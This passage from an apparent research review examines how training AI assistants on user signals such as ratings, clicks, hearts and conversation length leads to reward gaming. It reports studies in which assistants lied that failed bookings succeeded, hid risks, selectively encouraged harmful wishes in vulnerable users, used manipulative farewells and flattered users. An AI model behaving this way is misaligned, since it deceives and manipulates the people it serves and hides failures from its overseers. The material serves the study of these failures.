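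Causal Goodhart comes from acting on a correlation without considering what causes it. Students who know more get higher marks, but a teacher who alters the marks doesn't teach them anything. Likewise, people often thank an assistant that has solved their problem, but coaxing them into saying thanks doesn't solve it. The worked example is mainly a case of causal Goodhart. Among ordinary answers, a high signal is usually due to quality, but training can raise the signal by changing the manner of the answers while barely changing their quality.

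Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the supposedly historical story of British officials in India who paid a reward for dead cobras, which led some people to breed cobras and kill them for the reward. A user who deliberately rates harmful answers highly to steer a chatbot is this kind of adversary, and a trained model would be one too if it had learned to manipulate its own reward model.

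The variants often occur together, but they need different responses. More data reduces random noise in a reward model, but it won't stop people from thanking an assistant that prompts them to.

### Overoptimisation curves

Tracking true benefit during training would require human judgements at every stage. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label which answer in a pair was better, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a GPT-3 model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

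As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the trained model's probabilities for answers have moved from those of the starting model. If d is the square root of this divergence, two formulas fit the gold score well:

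choosing the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how steeply the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. With made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the formula for choosing among answers peaks at d = 2.5, where R is 1.25, and returns to 0 at d = 5. The peak corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The researchers worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

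Larger proxy models and more comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy hardly did better than guessing. A larger assistant started from a higher score but peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though the team warned that this might depend on their settings. They attributed most of the gap between α and the proxy's rise to regressional Goodhart, and the downward bend to extremal Goodhart. They doubted that their 2022 models were capable of adversarial strategies and warned that the curves might not hold for models that were.

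The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so these experiments leave out any difference between what people choose and what is good for them. With user signals, that difference may be the larger problem. In the worked example, charm affects users' reactions themselves. A reward model trained on unlimited data would learn S perfectly, but an assistant trained on it would still end up at −0.27.

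DPO has no separate reward model, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar curves for it, which fit the same formula as those for reinforcement learning. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the problem persists whether developers use a reward model, DPO or selection among finished answers.

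Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. They proved that in a simplified setting the true gain is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a recorded answer is relevant to the request. Whichever is smaller, K or the logarithm, sets the limit, so the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the data. They tested the general form of the law with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and it explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. Logarithms grow slowly. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm by only about 11%.

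True quality often rises and then falls during training, but not always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis in which true quality can improve throughout, peak and decline, get worse from the start, or get worse and then recover, depending on how the signal's errors relate to the true reward. In a legal reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward* (2026), the reward for surface features of the text climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, so the researchers had no early peak to use as a stopping point. A developer who sees the reward signal rise steadily needs a separate measure of benefit to tell which of these patterns the assistant is following.

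### Three routes of gaming

A model can game a signal that comes from users in three ways: by changing the user's state, by exploiting the sensor or decoder, and by changing which users or situations the developer measures.

An assistant's answer can change what the user feels or believes, and the signal then registers that change correctly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The assistant learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, and they gave it good ratings because they believed it. Other simulated users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and tended to rate the rest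 of the conversation more highly if they tried it and enjoyed it. With these users, the assistant learned to leave out the risks. The researchers acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, but it shows that an assistant can raise its ratings by changing what a person does between messages.

An assistant can raise the reading by exploiting the sensor or decoder, without making the user any more satisfied. Suppose a camera-based decoder treats a squint as a sign of annoyance. An assistant trained on its output might learn to write short lines that people can read without squinting, whatever the lines say. The judge that approved the reply "Thought Process:" failed in the same way. Reward models make this exploitation easier because they score answers that no user has seen, so nobody can object to an empty reply.

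The assistant can also affect which users or situations the developer measures. Suppose that 100 users all leave a rating, and 80 are happy and 20 are annoyed, so approval is 80%. If the next version is so tedious that half the annoyed users leave before rating it, approval rises to 80 out of 90, or 89%, although nobody has received better help. In the booking experiment, the assistant sometimes responded to a failed booking by questioning whether the user should travel, for example because of the weather. A user who drops the plan never finds out that the booking failed. Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions showed a milder form of this effect when it said goodbye early.

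A model can also learn to game the signal with only a few users. Williams and colleagues simulated therapy conversations in which some clients rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful wishes and others rewarded sound advice. Background descriptions suggested that the first group were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while still advising everyone else properly. Its average behaviour looked good, so a developer who checked only averages would miss the problem. The manipulative models also often did no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than before training. Real users may give fainter clues about themselves than these descriptions did, and the experiments used one small model from 2024.

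### The incentive to change what people want

An assistant can change a user's preferences as well as their feelings and beliefs. If those preferences supply the reward, training may favour answers that make people easier to please. The model doesn't need to plan this. Training will make answers that shift people's preferences more common if those answers tend to earn more reward later and training credits them for it.

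*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with Bob and a system that can show him conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one earns −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at +100. The total reward is therefore zero after two steps and +100 after three. A system that maximises Bob's total reward over three or more steps will convert him, even though the original Bob would not have wanted it to start.

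The result depends on which of Bob's preferences are used to judge the outcome. If his reactions at each moment provide the reward, as clicks do for a recommender system, the system can get more reward by converting him. Judging everything by his original preferences avoids this but can lock those preferences in. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what its client approved of at the start. If the client at first endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot would go on encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Following original preferences can also make someone miserable. In another example, a man dreams of being a poet, and an assistant trained on that preference keeps him pursuing it long after he has come to hate the life.

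Judging an assistant by the user's final preferences gives it the most freedom to influence people, because their earlier objections are ignored. If it changes a user's preferences in a single step, the user then approves of the change. Carroll and colleagues regard ordinary RLHF as close to this case, since annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Changing how far ahead the system optimises gives only partial protection. With a short horizon, training can't reward influence that takes many steps or raises reward only later, and Bob's system has nothing to gain in its first two steps. But some influence works immediately, such as clickbait, which gets a click today and loses the user's trust later. A system with a short horizon will favour clickbait, while one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it.

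Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for people whose preferences change, and every one either encouraged some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful. One of the strictest allows the system to act only if every version of the person, before and after any influence, would be at least as well off by their own standards as if the system did nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. A ban on all influence would also rule out much of what people want from an assistant. For example, a tutor changes what students find interesting, and a good therapist changes what clients want. The mathematics alone can't distinguish these cases from Bob's, because the same numbers can also describe a situation in which the influence seems welcome.

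This complicates using delayed judgements to approximate considered preferences. By the time a user looks back, a month of conversations with the assistant may have changed her standards. If she has come to prefer constant reassurance, her later rating will reward the assistant for having reassured her. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing people's preferences with how they would have developed without the system. To estimate this for an assistant, a developer has to find similar people who did not use it, or who used a different version, and ask them the same questions a month later.

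## Clicks, dwell time and return visits

Search engines and recommender systems trained on clicks, reading time and return visits long before chatbots did, so researchers have had two decades to work out which errors in these signals developers can correct.

### What a click can mean

People click a link before they see the page, so a click reflects the title or summary, and the page only indirectly. Clicks also depend on the link's position and the other options shown.

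In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) gave students ten questions to answer using Google, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, and tracked their eyes as they searched. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first far more often.

That could mean Google had put the better result on top. In a second round, the researchers swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole page for others, without telling them. Across the normal and swapped pages, the judges preferred the second result in 24 cases where the student clicked only one of the top two. In 15 of them, the student clicked the first. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, because people assume the search engine has put the best result at the top.

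They also found a quality bias, meaning that clicks depend on the relevance of the neighbouring results as well as the one clicked. On the reversed pages, students clicked on less relevant results on average, since there was little better near the top.

The correction is to treat clicks as comparisons. Suppose a user clicks the first, third and fifth results on a page. People mostly read down from the top, so she has probably seen the second and fourth and skipped them. The developer can infer that she preferred the third result to the second, and the fifth to both the second and the fourth. Her click on the first result yields no comparison, because she skipped nothing above it. These inferred preferences matched the judges' preferences 81% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 90% of the time. The method did about as well on the swapped and reversed pages, so it had largely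 dealt with both biases. Its output also has the same form as the paired choices used to train a reward model.

A similar rule assumes that users prefer a result they clicked to an unclicked one just below it. On normal pages this rule was right 84% of the time, but that figure overstates how informative the clicks were. The rule would have been right 62% of the time even if users had blindly clicked the top result for every search, because Google's order was usually sensible. On the reversed pages, it was right only 70% of the time.

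Correcting clicks for position doesn't correct for how attractive a title is. If a misleading title in third place draws a click and the two accurate titles above it don't, the method records a preference for the misleading page. In a 2005 study of ordinary search results, Joachims and colleagues found that clicks agreed slightly less with judgements of the pages themselves than with judgements of the summaries. Once a system is rewarded for clicks, however, it has an incentive to favour titles that overstate what the page offers.

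### What a minute can mean

Dwell time measures how long people stay after clicking, so it should catch some of these cases. People who follow a misleading title tend to leave quickly.

Early studies disagreed about whether reading time indicates interest or relevance. In their review, Joachims and colleagues cite one study in which reading time indicated interest in news stories and another in which reading time and scrolling predicted the relevance of web pages. A third found that reading time did not predict relevance in search tasks, because it varied so much between people and tasks.

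Part of the difficulty is that people sometimes want to spend more time and sometimes less. Someone reading the news for pleasure may be happy to read for another ten minutes, but someone looking for a phone number wants to finish quickly. The reversed Google page is an example of the second case. When the best results were at the bottom, students read more of the summaries and clicked less, 0.64 times per search instead of 0.80. A search engine rewarded for how much of the results page people read would have scored higher by reversing its ranking.

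A developer can correct dwell time for the length of the text. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word answer takes 75 seconds to read. If the user leaves after ten seconds, she may have given up or found what she needed in the first line. A long stay is no easier to interpret, because she may not be reading at all. Position affects dwell time too. When Chang and colleagues showed users two chatbot answers side by side, the users read the left one faster than the right.

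### Ranking a feed by engagement

Social media companies have gone furthest in optimizing for these signals. By April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply, retweet or linger for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested which tweets the ranking selected and whether users wanted them.

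In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that hid their ranked feed while collecting its first ten tweets. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. This chronological feed reflects users' own decisions about whom to follow, so comparing it with the ranked feed shows the effect of the ranking. Participants then saw both sets of tweets in random order. For each tweet, they reported what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

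Milli and colleagues report the differences between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers about the chronological feed varied. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made readers angrier by 0.27. Readers also felt sadder, more anxious and happier, but by smaller amounts. Among political tweets, the gap in expressed anger rose to 0.75. The ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24, and they lowered readers' opinion of their political opponents.

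Participants wanted to see the engagement-ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. For political tweets, a developer who relied on time spent would have concluded the opposite of what users said.

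The audit has some limitations. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the survey made them consider tweets they would normally scroll past. It also covers only one moment. Over the years, a ranking changes what people write and whom they follow, so it had already partly shaped the chronological feed. Stated preferences also have drawbacks. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by what participants said they wanted, the feed became less angry, but largely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side.

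Twitter's ranking could only choose among tweets people had already written. An assistant writes its own answers, so if anger or suspense holds users' attention, training can increase either one to whatever level earns the most reward.

### Films people click on and films they like

In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018) changed the training signal and followed users for a month, whereas the Twitter audit compared feeds at one moment. Their experiment ran on MovieLens, a website where people look up films, rate them and get recommendations. They randomly assigned 1,508 users to one of six recommenders.

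One recommender predicted how many stars a user would give a film. Another predicted whether the user would respond favourably to it, for example by opening its page, adding it to a wishlist or rating it at least four stars. Both used the same kind of mathematical model, so the differences between them should come mainly from the signals. A third learned to recommend films after which users returned to the site within a week.

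| Measure | Trained on ratings | Trained on actions | Trained on returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 | 10.5 |
| Further pages of films browsed per user | 41.8 | 72.6 | 35.2 |
| Front-page views with a favourable action | 7.4% | 14.7% | 10.1% |
| Front-page views with an unfavourable action | 2.0% | 5.2% | 4.1% |
| Average satisfaction | 2.89 | 3.03 | 2.62 |

The recommender trained on actions did much better on engagement. Its users browsed 74% more pages and were twice as likely to take a favourable action on the front page. But the rate of unfavourable actions (low ratings and clicks on "not interested") rose even more, to 2.6 times its former level. Satisfaction barely changed, and the small difference could easily be due to chance.

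Across the experiment, people who browsed more pages were less satisfied, which suggests that much of the browsing was effort. But this is only a correlation, and people who are hard to please may browse more. The satisfaction figures are also imprecise, since each survey question had only about 60 answers per recommender. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't show that training on actions made users worse off, but the extra activity brought no measurable gain in satisfaction.

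### Conversation length as a reward

Chatbots get few clicks, and Chang and colleagues point out that the meaning of those clicks is unclear. A user may have opened a source because the answer interested her or because she didn't believe it. Developers have therefore looked at whether the conversation continues.

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company used conversation length as a reward. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. They then labelled each of its replies in past conversations by what the user did next. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging only if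 the user sent another message.

The team trained a reward model to predict these labels. The chatbot then drafted several replies at each turn, four in the first experiments, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. In randomised tests, this lengthened conversations by up to 70%. Retention, the share of new users who were still coming back later, rose by more than 30% relative to the same chatbot without the reward model. These gains came from choosing among the chatbot's replies, without retraining it on the reward. In one series of tests, the benefit kept growing as the team added data, up to 24 million labelled replies.

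Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often. That's a reasonable starting point for an entertainment app, but labels based on whether the user replies can reward an assistant for failing. Suppose someone asks for help with a printer. The first three suggestions don't work, and she writes back each time to say so. The fourth works, and she closes the window. The four answers are labelled 1, 1, 1 and 0, so a reward model trained on many such conversations would learn to score suggestions higher when they leave the problem unsolved.

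Conversation length and return visits don't always rise together either. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), which analyses how people used Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo, reports that the tenth of users with the longest sessions had fewer of them, while the tenth with the most sessions had shorter ones. These correlations compare different people, so they don't show that long conversations drive users away. But developers can't assume that training on conversation length will raise retention elsewhere just because it did at Chai.

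### Keeping users past goodbye

A reward for longer conversations conflicts most clearly with what the user wants when the user is trying to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion chatbots do at that point. In records from three chatbots, 11% to 23% of conversations contained a goodbye, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one. An app can therefore often detect that a user is about to leave.

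The team first audited six companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o said it was leaving after four exchanges, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies used such a tactic.

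De Freitas and colleagues call these real farewells, although no person was leaving. The audit also doesn't establish why the apps behaved this way. Training on engagement could make a companion app clingy, but so could a developer's written instructions or the romantic fiction in a language model's training data.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

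| Reply to the goodbye | Extra messages | Extra seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protest that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

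Every tactic kept people longer than the plain farewell did. Participants then rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt on reading the reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers used these ratings to estimate which feelings explained the extra activity. Curiosity was the main explanation for the hint's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words under all five tactics but none of the extra time, which is consistent with short, irritated replies. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained any of the effect.

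The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote again after a manipulative reply, and found a similar pattern. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of participants answered politely, and a few comforted the chatbot or offered to talk later. A system that counts messages would record all of these replies as engagement.

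Another experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the hint. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and didn't change expected enjoyment.

The evidence that these tactics prolong conversations is strong, because the researchers assigned the replies at random. The evidence about feelings is weaker, because participants reported them afterwards and people who feel more curious may differ in other ways from those who feel less. The participants were also paid and had no history with the chatbot, and guilt may have more effect on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

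### Do return visits reveal value?

A defender of engagement signals could accept these findings but reply that they concern only single sessions. A trick may keep someone talking for another ten minutes, but people eventually abandon a product that wastes their time. On this view, a developer should ignore session length and message counts and reward return visits over weeks or months.

This argument has some support. In the MovieLens experiment, people who visited the site more often tended to be more satisfied, while those who browsed more pages per month tended to be less satisfied. The link with visits, however, was too uncertain to rule out chance. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and reflective selves also partly supports the argument, because its user stops returning once the sessions do more harm than good. But that user returns whether a session brings a benefit of 10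 or of 1, so a return visit shows only that the product had some value.

The goodbye experiments suggest that a retention reward might discourage the crude tactics but leave the most effective one in place. Clinging and coercion raised people's intention to quit by 24 to 28 points, so over time they would probably drive some users away. The hint produced by far the most extra messages without raising intention to quit. Participants found it more manipulative than a plain farewell, but apparently not enough to leave over it. However, they reported these intentions after reading a single imagined exchange, and someone who gets the same hint every evening may lose patience.

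Platforms test ranking changes partly to see whether users keep coming back, so Milli and colleagues predicted that Twitter's ranked feed would leave people happier and less angry, anxious or sad. Participants were happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Of the team's five main predictions, only this one failed.

The most direct test is the MovieLens recommender trained on return visits, which didn't bring people back more often or make them less likely to drop out of the experiment. Its average satisfaction score was the lowest of the six, though this could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues suspect that their model was too simple and had too little information about why people returned. The result is stronger evidence about how hard it is to learn from return visits than about whether they are worth pursuing.

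People also return for reasons that have little to do with benefit, such as a subscription, a habit or a problem the assistant failed to solve yesterday. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, nearly a quarter of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Developers who count visits could easily conclude that such people are satisfied. Others stay away because the assistant helped them. Someone who has learned to write spreadsheet formulas no longer needs to ask for them, and someone with one question about a tax return may not need to come back until next year.

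Even as a measure of popularity, retention is too slow and coarse to score individual answers. Irvine and colleagues note that a thirty-day figure takes thirty days to collect, and that each user has to stay with the same chatbot throughout. Suppose a developer gives two versions to 10,000 new users each, and 10% of users typically return on the thirtieth day. Only gaps of more than about 0.8 percentage points would stand out clearly from chance. A real improvement from 10% to 10.5% would usually go unnoticed, because chance often produces a difference that large. Each user also supplies only one yes or no for a whole month of answers, which doesn't show which answers made the difference. To train on retention, a developer has to find a quicker measure that predicts it, and Chai's choice of conversation length shows the risks of doing so.

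Retention is better suited to comparing finished versions of an assistant, as OpenAI does with patterns of use before a release. *CharacterFlywheel* also kept predictions of continued conversation out of the direct reward. But a comparison between versions can still favor one that games the metric. For example, a version of a companion that ended every chat by hinting that it had one more thing to say could score higher on time spent without scoring lower on return visits.

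## Thumbs, emoji reactions and other ratings by users

A rating is a user's judgement of one answer, unlike dwell time or a return visit. A thumbs-down almost certainly means the user is unhappy about something. To collect ratings, the developer needs to add little more than a button.

Ratings often reveal real failures. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If an assistant's calendar tool starts booking meetings an hour late after the clocks change, thumbs-downs will pile up on calendar requests, and a developer who reads a few dozen of those conversations can find the fault. Paid annotators would probably miss it because they don't attend the meetings being booked.

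Some evidence also links ratings to lasting use. Han and colleagues compared new Meta AI users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for how much they used the chatbot at the start. When the share of answers with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. If 20% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds would mean that 21.3% stay.

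That is modest support, because people who leave hearts may be the ones who already liked the chatbot. Ten percentage points is also 100 times the average answer's 0.1% chance of getting a heart. Meta's training on hearts raised that chance by at most 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, and the same relationship held for such small changes, the odds of staying would rise by only about 0.02%.

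### How well Meta could predict hearts

Han's team tested P[Love], the reward model that predicts hearts, on 5,000 conversations that took place after those in its training data. Given a random answer that received a heart and a random answer that did not, P[Love] scored the first one higher 85% of the time.

Those two answers usually come from different conversations, so the model can rank them correctly without assessing their quality. A user who has just written "thank you so much" is probably more likely to leave a heart than one who asks for a tax threshold, whatever the chatbot replies.

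Han's team studied this problem with a public set of paired answers that people had already compared. They discarded one answer from each pair at random, labelled the other as good or bad, and trained a reward model on these single answers. Its accuracy at picking the preferred answer in new pairs was only 3% lower than that of a model trained on full pairs. But because the answers were discarded at random, the user's request didn't help predict the label. In Meta's data it does, because hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

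P[Love] was very good at comparing whole versions of the chatbot. The team ran ten versions on the same 10,000 prompts and averaged each version's scores. The averages correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts each version produced in live tests. Han and colleagues therefore recommend P[Love] as one check before a release, alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. On its own, it would give too much weight to a positive tone. It was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals.

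Meta had not trained any of the ten versions directly for hearts. The next test compared three versions that differed only in the weight that training gave to P[Love].

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
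| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

P[Love] correctly predicted that hearts would rise at both weights, but its average score rose more than the hearts did, by 18% at the lower weight and 33% at the higher. The gain in hearts at the lower weight is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to 19%, compared with 19% to 37% at the higher weight. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats messages as independent even though one person can send many.

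The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. Han and colleagues report that it declined by 4% and 16%, but the pairwise formula conveys the size of the decline better. If every answer lost 0.25 points, annotators would prefer the answer from the version without hearts about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for a loss of 0.07 points.

Some of this loss comes from dilution. Without hearts, helpfulness had 70% of the total weight. Adding hearts at 0.3 cut helpfulness's share to 0.7 out of 1.3, or 54%, even though its own weight stayed at 0.7.

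### Why the chatbot kept saying "bye"

Users often left a heart as they finished a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one as the average message in the training data. P[Love] learned this association, and training then made farewells more common.

The most heavily trained version said goodbye at odd moments. In one high-scoring reply to a greeting, it said that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and it did so again after each further line. Han and colleagues found this behaviour most often when a message contained no clear request. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts. A reward for longer conversations, like the one at Chai, would have the opposite effect.

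The farewells explain little of the 28% gain, however. If every extra message containing "bye" earned hearts at twice the average rate, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Much of the rest probably came from the more cheerful tone, since hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A developer can count how often a chatbot says "bye", but judging when encouragement has become excessive is much harder. Han and colleagues acknowledge that reading samples by hand misses subtler changes. For the farewells, they suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness.

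### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong with the model. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

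OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also found cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but no evidence that memory does so generally.

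Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was not an independent check on the new reward, because its measures also included thumbs ratings. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

OpenAI's expert testers also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. But they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. It therefore had to weigh a few people's impressions against favourable test results and happy users. OpenAI released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

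OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and flaws in personality as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more influence, let volunteers try some versions early and publicly explain even small updates. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback and would change how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

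The incident is weaker evidence about ratings than Meta's experiment. Meta varied only the weight on hearts and assigned users at random, so the change in weight caused the differences between its versions. OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison that separates them. Its first statement also said it already used thumbs to shape its models, which makes it harder to tell how much of the training method was new. The incident does show that a model can pass a trial with real users because of a fault that becomes obvious within days.

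By the end of 2025, OpenAI was showing renewed interest in user signals. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman sent staff a memo on 1 December calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and for delays to other work, such as agents and advertising. A press report that Low (2025) reposted on his blog quotes the memo as asking for "better use of user signals" and describes these signals as a controversial source of training data. Bloomberg, however, reported that Altman didn't say exactly which fixes should come first. "Better use" could mean giving ratings more weight in training, using them to choose between versions, or using them to find faults, so the phrase doesn't show that OpenAI went back to the recipe behind the April update.

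### How people rate an assistant that takes their side

Experimental evidence supports OpenAI's suspicion that users favour agreeable answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict with another person and discuss it with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. Some talked to a version that took their side, and the rest to a critical one. In their 2025 preprint with the same title, they explain that they instructed the first version to treat the participant's actions as justified and the second to treat them as unjustified.

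Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. They rated the quality of the agreeing version 0.46 points higher and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, by 1.03 points, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by 0.49 points. A developer who collected only the quality ratings would have picked the agreeing version. The gap in quality is small, but training can exploit a small advantage if it is consistent.

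In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each read one supportive or critical reply, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Participants' ratings followed the same pattern as before. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of those who read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with 50% of those who read a supportive one.

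People seemed unable to tell that the assistant was flattering them. They described the agreeing version as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Their ratings also depended on who they thought had written the reply. In one experiment, participants who were told that a person had written a reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher than those who were told that an AI had written the same text. That gap is larger than the one between the agreeing and critical versions in the live conversations.

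The experiments compared responses that backed participants with responses that blamed them, so they don't show how people would rate a tactful answer that gives both sides. The researchers left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval. They also didn't establish who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The Reddit disputes are better evidence of harm, although the verdicts reflect the norms of one online community.

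*Who's in Charge?* adds evidence from voluntary user ratings. Researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group used an automated tool to find Claude.ai conversations that might disempower users. They looked for three kinds of risk. The assistant might encourage false beliefs, such as a user's theory that the police are watching him. It might make moral judgements for the user, for example by declaring a partner toxic and telling the user to leave. Or it might take over personal actions, for example by scripting an entire courtship, including which emoji to use and how many hours to wait before replying.

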